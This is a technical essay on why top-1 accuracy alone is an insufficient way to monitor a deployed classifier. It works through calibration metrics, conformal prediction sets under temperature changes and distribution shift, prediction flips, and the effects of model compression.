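# Is top-1 accuracy enough to monitor a deployed classifier? When scores shift and accuracy does not

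## What a classifier outputs and what it means for it to be reliable

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a species, or a scan to "benign" or "malignant". A neural classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Teams often monitor a deployed classifier by top-1 accuracy alone, which is the share of inputs whose highest-scoring class is the true class.

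Top-1 accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. The scores can change substantially without changing the order of the classes, and many systems act on the scores themselves. For example, a clinic treats a score as a patient's risk, and a moderation queue sends low-confidence cases to a person. So whether accuracy is enough depends mostly on how the output is used.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly. It divides the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as separate from accuracy. Predictability carries over most directly to an ordinary classifier. It means that a system's confidence indicates how well it will do, so that a user can decide whether to act, verify or defer.

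### One input, three classes

Suppose a camera over a conveyor belt photographs machine parts, and a classifier sorts them into intact, scratched and cracked. For one part the network produces the raw numbers 2, 1 and 0. These are the logits. Softmax turns them into positive scores that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives scores of about 0.665 for intact, 0.245 for scratched and 0.090 for cracked. The predicted class (the argmax) is intact, and its score, 0.665, is called the confidence. The scores depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three scores.

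Many systems divide the logits by a positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the scores for the same part flatten to about 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. At 0.5, they sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a very high temperature pushes every score towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and a temperature near zero brings the top class's score close to 1. The prediction stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number cannot change their order.

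The formula does not guarantee that the scores are accurate probabilities, even though they look like probabilities. Labelled outcomes are needed to check whether predictions with a score of 0.665 are correct about 66.5% of the time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

That check is calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often its predictions are correct. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the ideal as P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, because the part on the belt is either intact or not, and no single outcome can show that 0.665 was the right confidence.

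A model's accuracy does not determine how well calibrated it is. A model that is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, while a much more accurate model can be badly overconfident. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while its probabilities got worse. Their measurements no longer represent current models. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

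The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. For example, suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10. The second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 26 are correct, so accuracy exceeds confidence by 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Comparing overall confidence (0.78) with overall accuracy (0.74) gives a gap of only 0.04, because underconfidence in the second bin partly cancels overconfidence in the first.

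Lane lists seven weaknesses of ECE, which matter to anyone who plots it weekly. For a model whose true calibration is fixed, ECE falls as the number of data points grows, so it can be lower in a busy week than in a quiet one even if the model hasn't changed. ECE also covers only the top class. And a model can have a perfect ECE without having learned anything about the inputs. For example, if 60% of examples belong to one class, a model can achieve this by giving that class a probability of 60% on every input.

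ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) recomputed the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice benchmark with different bin counts and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 bins and 20. That model's stated confidences cluster on a few round values such as 95 and 100, which makes the placement of bin edges unusually important, so I expect a smaller effect for smoothly spread softmax scores.

 

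*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that the number of bins can determine which of two models looks better calibrated. A team that tracks ECE over time should at least keep the bins and the sample size fixed.

ECE does not check the runner-up scores, even when it is perfect. Lane distinguishes three kinds of calibration. Confidence calibration concerns only the top class. Class-wise calibration requires each class's score to match that class's frequency, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of scores to be right at once. For the part on the belt, 0.665 could be a reliable score for "intact" while the split between scratched and cracked is badly off. If cracks are dangerous, the factory needs that split to be right.

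The Brier score takes in the whole vector and needs no bins. For one input it is the sum over classes of the squared gap between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

Brier = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)²

If the part is intact, its Brier score is 0.335² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.18. If it is scratched, the score is about 1.02, and if it is cracked, about 1.33; lower scores are better. Some authors divide by the number of classes, which would turn 0.18 into 0.06, so readers should check that two published Brier scores use the same formula before comparing them.

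The average Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell classes apart. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, separates them:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is how much the scores, once recalibrated, would improve on always predicting the base rates. Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is. Resin applied this split to seven image classifiers before and after histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed there. On CIFAR-100, when the new scores were not rescaled to sum to one, average miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (the paper multiplies these values by 100). Accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.483, and the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865. The miscalibration figure measures class-wise calibration, and the same scores have a large calibration error under the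 stricter multiclass definition. Still, like accuracy, calibration is not enough on its own, because a team watching only the class-wise figure would have seen an improvement while accuracy fell.

### Prediction sets

Instead of trusting the scores as probabilities, a team can use labelled data to turn them into a short list of candidate labels with a known error rate. Split conformal prediction does this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic version for a softmax classifier:

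1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. About 1,000 is enough for most purposes.
2. For each example, compute a nonconformity score: one minus the softmax score of the true label. A high value means that the true label fitted the model's output badly.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, rounding up to a whole number. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is the 901st.
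4. For a new input, compute one minus the softmax score for every possible label, and return all labels whose value is at or below the threshold.

For the part on the belt, the three values are 0.335 for intact, 0.755 for scratched and 0.910 for cracked. A threshold of 0.80 gives the prediction set {intact, scratched}, 0.70 gives {intact}, and 0.30 gives the empty set.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. If new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on average, however poor the model. This is because a new input's true-label score, ranked together with the n calibration scores, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it falls within the first ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ ranks is therefore at least 1 − α.

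The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one would make no statistical difference. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption. The same rule must also score the calibration examples and the new one, so changing the temperature without recomputing the threshold can break the guarantee even if the inputs have not changed.

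Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any particular set will be a little off. Angelopoulos and Bates report that, for n = 1,000 and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that the finite test set used to measure coverage adds more random variation. An observed coverage of 89% is therefore not evidence of a fault.

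The guarantee also averages over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population split 90/10 between two groups. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is still 90%. On the belt, if fewer than 10% of parts are cracked, a method with 90% coverage could miss every crack.

Listing every label also guarantees coverage, so set size matters. At equal coverage, smaller sets are more useful, and a good method gives small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs. Boman notes that empty sets become frequent only when the allowed error rate, α, is higher than it needs to be.

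### When new data differ from old

Exchangeability fails when the source of the data changes, and the literature sorts such changes by what moves and what stays put.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.
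- Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the inputs within each class look as they did before, as when a worn tool starts to crack more parts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it by the same split.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, as when the factory tightens its standard and parts that used to count as scratched now count as cracked.

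Real changes often mix them. A new supplier may bring different metal and a different crack rate in the same week.

### Three uses of the same output

Some systems use only the predicted label, such as a photo library that files pictures by species. Such a system is reliable if the model ranks the right class first often enough on the inputs it now receives, provided that errors are about equally serious whichever classes they involve. Accuracy on recent labelled inputs measures this directly. If the scores drift but the ranking of classes does not change, the library files every picture as before, and an alarm about the scores would lead someone to investigate a problem that users do not have.

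Overall accuracy can be the wrong summary even when only the predicted labels are used, because some errors matter more than others. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, describes screening for a rare condition, where a model that predicts the majority class for every patient has high accuracy and no clinical value.

Other systems use the score as a probability, to report a risk or to weigh one cost against another. Suppose that letting a cracked part through costs 20 and pulling a part off the belt for inspection costs 1. At a crack score of 0.090, letting the part through has an expected cost of 1.8, so the factory should inspect it, even though "cracked" had the lowest score of the three classes. At the sharper temperature of 0.5, the crack score was 0.016, so the expected cost is 0.32 and the part goes through. The predicted label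 is "intact" both times. This use requires the scores to be calibrated for every class whose cost enters the sum. If they are, acting on the probabilities directly is the best policy for minimising expected loss, a standard result that *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) takes as its baseline.

A team that inspects the fifty most suspicious parts each day only needs the classifier to rank parts by risk, so the scores themselves can be wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between good ranking and accurate probabilities with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation study of 894 women, when a malignant case was paired with a benign one, the malignant case had the higher score 91% of the time. Yet the study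 found 23% more malignancies than the model's probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the ranking, but it would steer even women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they need.

That surgery decision is an example of the remaining use, in which a system compares a score with a cut-off and then abstains, raises an alarm or hands the case to a person. For ADNEX, clinicians often recommend advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is 10% or more. This cut-off reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each malignant tumour treated. In the validation study, 578 women were above the cut-off, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women below it, 20 had a malignant tumour. Accuracy at this cut-off is 0.79, which counts each of the 20 missed cancers the same as each of the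 164 unnecessary operations.

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model to correct its underestimates. The Brier score improved, as did every other measure that only the true probabilities can optimise. Accuracy at the 10% cut-off got worse. More of the malignant tumours were now above the line and so were more of the benign ones, which is the right trade when a missed cancer is nine times as bad, and accuracy counts it as a loss. (Top-1 accuracy for two classes corresponds to a cut-off of 50%, which is even further from the clinical decision.)

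A threshold derived from costs, like the 10% one, works only if the probabilities around it are calibrated. A threshold tuned on held-out data, such as a conformal threshold or a rule that sends the least confident cases to a person, can work with badly calibrated scores, but only if the scores still mean what they meant when the threshold was tuned. Anyone who uses a frozen threshold, which is fixed before deployment and kept after the model or the data changes, is assuming that they do.

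A prediction set also requires a different decision rule, because it lists labels without their probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a cautious rule, which treats every label in the set as possible and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a rule of this kind is optimal for risk-averse decision makers, who care more about the loss they can rule out at a chosen confidence level than about the average loss. The cautious rule and the expected-cost calculation can lead to different decisions about the same part. With a threshold of 0.80, the set was {intact, scratched}. The cautious rule lets the part through because the set doesn't include a crack, while the expected-cost calculation, using the same softmax scores, removes it.

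## Why accuracy can stay the same while scores change

Top-1 accuracy can stay at 84% because every predicted class is the same as before, because as many predictions became right as became wrong, or because the inputs changed in ways whose effects on accuracy cancel out. The scores can change a lot in all three cases, but each case causes different problems downstream.

### Changes that keep every prediction

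The top score for the part on the belt was 0.867 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.506 at a temperature of 2, but "intact" ranked first both times. Dividing the logits by the temperature keeps them in order. Softmax does too, because it applies an increasing function to each logit and divides the results by a total that all the classes share.

The same argument applies to many changes besides temperature. Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, call a change to the logits order preserving if it keeps the ranking of the classes on every input. Applying the same strictly increasing function to all the logits of an input preserves their order. The function can differ between inputs because the definition only compares classes within one input. A change could therefore sharpen the scores on one photograph and flatten them on the next without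 altering any prediction or top-k list (the k highest-scoring classes).

Calibration has no such protection. Suppose that every input has the logits 2, 1 and 0, and that the model is right 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 its confidence is 0.167 too high, and at a temperature of 2 it is 0.194 too low. All the predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is simply the distance between accuracy a and the shared confidence q:

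ECE = |a − q|

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that ECE also depends on accuracy. If the scores did not change and confidence stayed at 0.867, but accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.70, the ECE would rise from 0.117 to 0.167. ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases it only from 0.167 to 0.194, although the model goes from clearly overconfident to clearly underconfident. A plot of the signed gap between confidence and accuracy would show a swing of about 0.36.

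Real models show a similar spread. Zhan and Shen applied several order-preserving recalibration methods to an image network trained on CIFAR-100, and its test error stayed at 20.78%. Its ECE fell from 11.77% to 4.44% with a single fitted temperature, and to 1.89% with their own method, which gives each input its own increasing function. Histogram binning, which can change the ranking of the classes, raised the test error to 22.22%.

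*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that any linear change to the logits that never alters the top class has the same effect on the scores as a change of temperature. A linear change here means multiplying the logits by a fixed matrix and adding fixed numbers. Adding 0.5 to the logit for "cracked" on every input is not equivalent to a change of temperature, so it must change the prediction on some possible input, though that input may never come down the belt.

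Mattei and Loureiro also show that, on any one input, raising the temperature never raises the top score. But changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher top score, and therefore which cases a reviewer sees, even though every prediction stays the same. Suppose the least confident parts are sent to a person first, and part A has logits of 10, 9 and 0 while part B has logits of 10, 8.5 and 8.5. At a temperature of 2, their confidences are 0.620 and 0.514, so B goes first. At 0.5, they are 0.881 and 0.909, so A goes first. At low temperatures confidence depends mostly on the closest competing class, whereas at high temperatures the number of competing classes matters more. With only two classes the order cannot change, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits.

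Most changes to a serving configuration affect the logits less uniformly than a temperature does. Lower numerical precision, for example, moves each logit by a slightly different amount. Kumar, Baruah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation*, give a short proof that this can change a model's uncertainty without changing the label. Suppose two classes have logits a and 0, with a positive, and rounding lowers the higher logit by δ and raises the lower one by δ. The label stays the same as long as δ is less than a/2, but the gap shrinks from a to a − 2δ, and with two classes the gap determines the scores. With a = 2 and δ = 0.5, confidence falls from 0.881 to 0.731. If the rounding went the other way, confidence would rise.

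The same reasoning applies to any number of classes. If no logit moves by more than ε, every input whose top two logits are more than 2ε apart keeps its prediction. Small perturbations can therefore change the scores on every input but change predictions only where the top two logits are close.

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, so it can stay the same when the order of the other classes changes. Zhan and Shen found an example in InvLT, a recalibration method that uses a penalty to encourage the function it learns to be increasing but does not guarantee it. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, four of the ten learned functions were decreasing over a range containing 32% to 55% of all test logits, which reversed the order of many low-ranked classes. The top logits were all far above that range, so no prediction changed. The ECE of these four runs was between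 0.29% and 0.57%, similar to that of the others. A decision that uses only the top two or three classes would probably not be affected, but a system that uses the full ranking would be.

### Flips that cancel

Accuracy can also stay flat while many individual predictions change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) distinguishes positive flips, where the old version of a model was wrong and the new one is right, from negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. Only these two kinds affect accuracy:

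new accuracy − old accuracy = share newly correct − share newly wrong

Suppose the old version is right on 840 of 1,000 parts. The new version gets 50 of the other 160 right but misclassifies 50 of the original 840. Accuracy stays at 84%, but 10% of the parts have a different label. Any parts that switch from one wrong class to another add to that 10% without affecting accuracy.

Two versions can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) uses this to show that the share of inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two versions that are both 84% accurate could therefore disagree on anywhere from zero to 32% of inputs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an upgrade from 90% to 91% accuracy, which could change between 1% and 19% of predictions. At the upper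 end, 10% of inputs become right and 9% become wrong.

Cancellation on this scale doesn't have to be a coincidence, because small perturbations flip only close calls. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a part 0.41 for scratched and 0.40 for intact, and a perturbation swaps the two scores. The chance that the prediction is right falls from 41% to 40%. If this happened on 10% of all inputs, expected accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an update left the predictions unchanged.

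Whether flips matter depends on how the classifier is used. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats flips between two wrong labels as benign and concentrates on negative flips, which upset users' expectations about what the model gets right. That is reasonable when all errors are equally serious, which they aren't on the belt. If the model labels a cracked part "scratched", the part may go to rework, where somebody handles it, but if the label flips to "intact", the part ships.

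Flips from right to wrong can also concentrate in one class. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 parts are cracked and the old version catches 80 of them. If the 50 new errors are all on cracked parts and the 50 corrected errors are all on intact parts, accuracy stays at 84%, but the new version catches only 30 of the cracked parts.

### A different mix of inputs

The model may not have changed at all. Suppose that last month the belt carried one kind of part, on which the classifier was right 84% of the time. This month half the parts are of a simpler kind, with an accuracy of 95%, and half are of a harder kind, with an accuracy of 73%. Overall accuracy is the same:

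0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.84

The scores change according to how well confidence follows difficulty. If it follows perfectly, every part had a confidence of 0.84 last month, and this month half have 0.95 and half have 0.73. The model is calibrated in both months, and its mean confidence is unchanged. But if the factory sends every part with a confidence below 0.80 to an inspector, the share of parts inspected rises from zero to half.

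Now suppose the model gives every part, simple or hard, a confidence of 0.84. The score distribution is the same in both months, and the ECE is zero in both. Yet the model is underconfident by 11 points on the simple parts and overconfident by 11 points on the hard ones. Charts of overall accuracy, confidence and ECE would all be flat. Finding the problem would require breaking accuracy down by kind of part.

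A change of mix can also hide a real decline. Start with the two kinds in equal parts, and let the share of simple parts rise to 75% while accuracy falls by 5.5 points on both kinds:

0.75 × 0.895 + 0.25 × 0.675 = 0.84

The model has become worse on every kind of part it handles, and accuracy has not moved. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, set out the standard way to separate the two effects. For groups of inputs with shares w and accuracies a, and with primes marking the new values, it is:

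change in accuracy = Σ (w′ − w) · a + Σ w′ · (a′ − a)

The first sum, +0.055 here, is the effect of the new mix at the old accuracies. The second, −0.055 here, is the effect of the new accuracies on the new mix.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The average difference of two points may not matter clinically, but the change within some group of patients could still be large enough to cause harm. They add that splitting the difference into the effects of a new patient mix and of changed outcomes is only a partial answer, because the two may affect different patients, and each group may need a different remedy.

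### Coverage with a frozen threshold

The consequences are easiest to calculate for prediction sets. In the earlier example, every input has logits of 2, 1 and 0. The true label is the top-ranked class for 70% of inputs, the second for 25% and the third for 5%. The allowed error rate α is 0.1, so the target coverage is 90%.

The team sets the threshold at a temperature of 2. One minus the softmax score is 0.494 for the top class, 0.693 for the runner-up and 0.814 for the last class. In a large calibration set, 70% of the true labels have a nonconformity score of 0.494 and the next 25% have 0.693, so the 90% point is 0.693. With that threshold, every prediction set contains the top two labels, and coverage is 95%. (It overshoots the target because the scores take only three values.)

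Then someone lowers the temperature to 0.5 and keeps the threshold at 0.693. The three values become 0.133, 0.883 and 0.984, so only the top class is still below the threshold. Every set now has one label, and coverage is 70%. Accuracy is 70% both before and after the change.

The frozen threshold causes the loss. If the team recomputed it at the new temperature, it would be 0.883, and the sets would again have two labels and 95% coverage. Dabah and Tirer tested this in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), using six combinations of image dataset and model. When they computed the threshold after adjusting the temperature, coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target every time.

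A more accurate model can lose all of its coverage. Suppose the true label is the top class for 95% of inputs and the runner-up for the rest. The team sets the threshold at a temperature of 0.5. More than 90% of the true labels have a nonconformity score of 0.133, so that becomes the threshold, and every set contains only the top class. Coverage is 95%. At a temperature of 2, every label has a score of at least 0.494, which is above the threshold, so every set is empty. Coverage falls to zero, while accuracy is still 95%.

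*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measures coverage losses in language models and also proves that coverage can fall to zero. The proof uses an abstract example in which every calibration score is 0 and every deployment score is 1. For the 95% accurate model, a temperature change alone is enough to reduce coverage to zero.

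The two models and the two directions of change give four cases:

| Accuracy | Temperature at calibration | Frozen threshold | Temperature in use | Labels per set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 2 → 1 | 95% → 70% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.883 | 2 | 2 → 3 | 95% → 100% |
| 95% | 2 | 0.494 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 95% → 95% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.133 | 2 | 1 → 0 | 95% → 0% |

Sharpening lowers coverage for the 70% model, while flattening lowers it for the 95% model, because only the second model's accuracy exceeds 1 − α. If accuracy does not exceed 1 − α, the top class alone cannot reach the target coverage, so the threshold has to be loose enough to include some runners-up. Sharpening lowers the runners-up's scores, so they drop out of the sets and coverage falls. If accuracy does exceed 1 − α, the threshold can be strict enough to include only top classes. Sharpening raises their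 scores and keeps them in the sets, but flattening lowers their scores, so they drop out and coverage falls.

If sharpening brings the temperature close enough to zero, then for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, every prediction set contains only the top class, so coverage equals accuracy. Coverage is then below the target exactly when accuracy is below 1 − α.

The effect of flattening depends on the frozen threshold and the number of classes. With K classes, a very high temperature brings every label's nonconformity score close to 1 − 1/K. The prediction sets end up empty if the threshold is below that value and list every class if it is above. With three classes the value is 0.667, so the 95% model's sets end up empty (threshold 0.133) and the 70% model's sets list every class (threshold 0.883). With 1,000 classes the value is 0.999, which is higher than most practical thresholds,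 so enough flattening would empty an inaccurate model's sets too. Flattening is therefore not necessarily the safe direction when there are many classes.

The effects of moderate changes on real inputs are harder to predict, because sharpening can raise a close runner-up's score. With logits of 2, 1.9 and 0, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises the runner-up's score from 0.410 to 0.446, while the last class's score falls. Doula and Mühlhäuser therefore claim only that a mismatch between calibration and deployment removes the guarantee. Coverage may then fall, rise or barely change.

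Accurate models can produce empty sets even without a mismatch. Dabah and Tirer used two models with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a 90% target, the average set had 0.91 labels, so at least 9% of the sets were empty. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports almost 19% empty sets for a very accurate breast cancer classifier with an 80% target. In such systems the threshold already excludes some top classes, and slightly flatter scores will exclude more.

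### Only movement across the threshold counts

A prediction set contains the true label exactly when the true label's nonconformity score is at or below the threshold q. Coverage is therefore the share of true-label scores at or below q, which is the cumulative distribution F of those scores, evaluated at q. If the threshold stays fixed while the distribution changes, then:

coverage loss = F_old(q) − F_new(q)

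*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) both define the coverage gap as the absolute value of this difference. For the 70% model whose temperature changes from 2 to 0.5, the gap is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

When the same inputs go through both versions, the loss in coverage has the same form as the accuracy equation for flips. It equals the share of true-label scores that rose above the threshold, minus the share that fell to it or below. In the example, 25% of the scores rose from 0.693 to 0.883 and crossed the threshold. Another 70% moved further, falling from 0.494 to 0.133, but this had no effect on coverage because they were below the threshold both before and after.

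This limits what we can learn about coverage from a general measure of distance between score distributions. Xu and colleagues point out that the coverage gap can be no larger than the greatest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions, the statistic used in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For the 70% model, that distance is 0.70 and the coverage loss is 0.25. When the 95% model goes from a temperature of 2 to 0.5, the distance is 0.95 and the loss is zero. A small distance is more informative, since a distance of 0.02 means coverage cannot have changed by more than two percentage points at any threshold.

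Xu and colleagues object more strongly to total variation, another common distance, because it takes no account of where two distributions differ. The four cases in the table bear them out. Total variation is 1, its maximum, in all of them, because no true-label score occurs both before and after the change. The changes in coverage range from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 95. (Their own work concerns the prediction of continuous quantities, but the identity depends only on the scores, so it holds for classifiers too.)

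All these distances compare the scores that the classifier gives to the true labels, so a team needs labelled data to compute them. The confidence scores that a team can collect without labels have a different distribution.

### What accuracy still constrains

If every prediction set includes the top class, coverage is at least as high as accuracy, because a set then contains the true label whenever the top class is correct. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds the top class to any set that would otherwise be empty, and notes that enlarging a set cannot break a coverage guarantee. For the 95% model at a temperature of 2, this fix raises coverage from zero back to 95%.

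With this fix, a team whose accuracy stays above its coverage target can check average coverage by watching accuracy alone, however much the scores shift. The fix doesn't help the 70% model, because its one-label sets already contain the top class. It also doesn't limit the size of the sets, which could grow to include every label.

Accuracy also gives a lower bound on ECE when a team combines it with mean confidence, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE:

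|accuracy − mean confidence| ≤ ECE

A large gap between the two averages therefore proves miscalibration, but a gap of zero does not rule it out.

Without mean confidence, accuracy says very little about calibration. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE is at most the average distance between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Confidence is never below 1/K, so this distance is at most 1 − 1/K for a correct prediction and at most 1 for a wrong one. For a model with accuracy a, it follows that:

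ECE ≤ a · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − a) = 1 − a/K

With three classes and 84% accuracy, the upper bound on ECE is 0.72. Someone who knew the true labels could bring ECE arbitrarily close to that bound without changing any prediction, by flattening the scores where the model is right and sharpening them where it is wrong. Ordinary updates aren't designed to do this, but a model with 84% accuracy can have an ECE of zero or of nearly 0.72.

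## Checking predictions and calibration after compression or a serving change

Teams often modify a trained classifier without meaning to change its predictions. They compress it to save memory, move it to cheaper hardware, or run it on more inputs at once. Afterwards, they commonly check whether its accuracy on a benchmark has changed.

Quantization is a kind of compression that rounds a model's weights, and sometimes the intermediate values it computes, to numbers with fewer bits (usually 8 or 4 instead of 32 or 16). Pruning, another kind, removes parts of the model, from single weights to whole layers.

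### Similar accuracy, different answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on accuracy alone to check compressed language models. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and ran them on seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests, where a language model works as a classifier over the options. Accuracy changed by only 0–2%, but under every scheme except the mildest, a large share of answers (up to 13.6%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

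Their definition of a flip is narrower than the one used so far because it excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would have raised the counts by 19% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, and by 43% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which measure how far the compressed model has moved from the original. They want compression reports to include both, since the aim of compression is to replace a model without users noticing. They propose two distance metrics, flips and KL divergence. For one input with old scores p and new scores q, KL divergence is:

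KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of scores are identical. For the part on the belt, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the scores from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. This gives a KL divergence of 0.16 without a flip. For language models, KL divergence is averaged over the tokens (word pieces) of the answer options as well as over the questions. On MMLU, KL divergence and flips gave almost the same ranking of the compressed models, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

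Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy might be enough when the deployed task closely matches the benchmark. Their main evidence that flips do harm even when accuracy holds is that models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversations. That is a good reason to distrust multiple-choice accuracy as a test of a chatbot, but it doesn't show that flips harm a system that uses only the predicted label.

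*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports a more recent example with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that is closer to an ordinary classifier. Laya reads a text, a question and some named options, and gives each option a probability. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, compressing the model by rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 171 answers (21.4%), but accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. Of the changed answers, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong option to another.

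This was a stress test on kinds of question Laya had not been trained on, and it got only 36.8% of them right. On 1,221 items that resembled its training data, the same rounding changed 4.3% of answers.

### Estimating flips from divergence

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence but no flip count. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how to convert the divergence into a flip count, using 802 altered copies of 19 open language models on five collections of text. The copies were altered in nine ways, including rounding, several pruning methods, layer removal and adding random noise to the weights. The original and the copy read the same text, and a flip was any position where their most likely next tokens differed, so the classes here are the entries of a vocabulary.

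For a given model and text collection, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the divergence:

flip rate ≈ κ · √KL

If a small change moves the logits by an amount proportional to ε, the gap between the top two logits also moves in proportion to ε, and so does the number of flips. KL divergence grows with ε², so the number of flips grows with the square root of KL divergence. The fitted exponents were close to one half, though often not exactly.

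The coefficient κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and text collections. A KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that about 1% of predictions changed, or nearly 6%. Total variation converts more reliably:

TV = ½ · Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Total variation here measures the distance between the old and new scores on a single input, rather than between distributions of scores over many inputs as it did earlier. Felicio averages this distance over the inputs. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95% of the copies. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence was higher for the copy with fewer flips in 11% of these pairs, and total variation was in 1%. Within a single model and text collection, KL divergence misordered only 0.2% of pairs.

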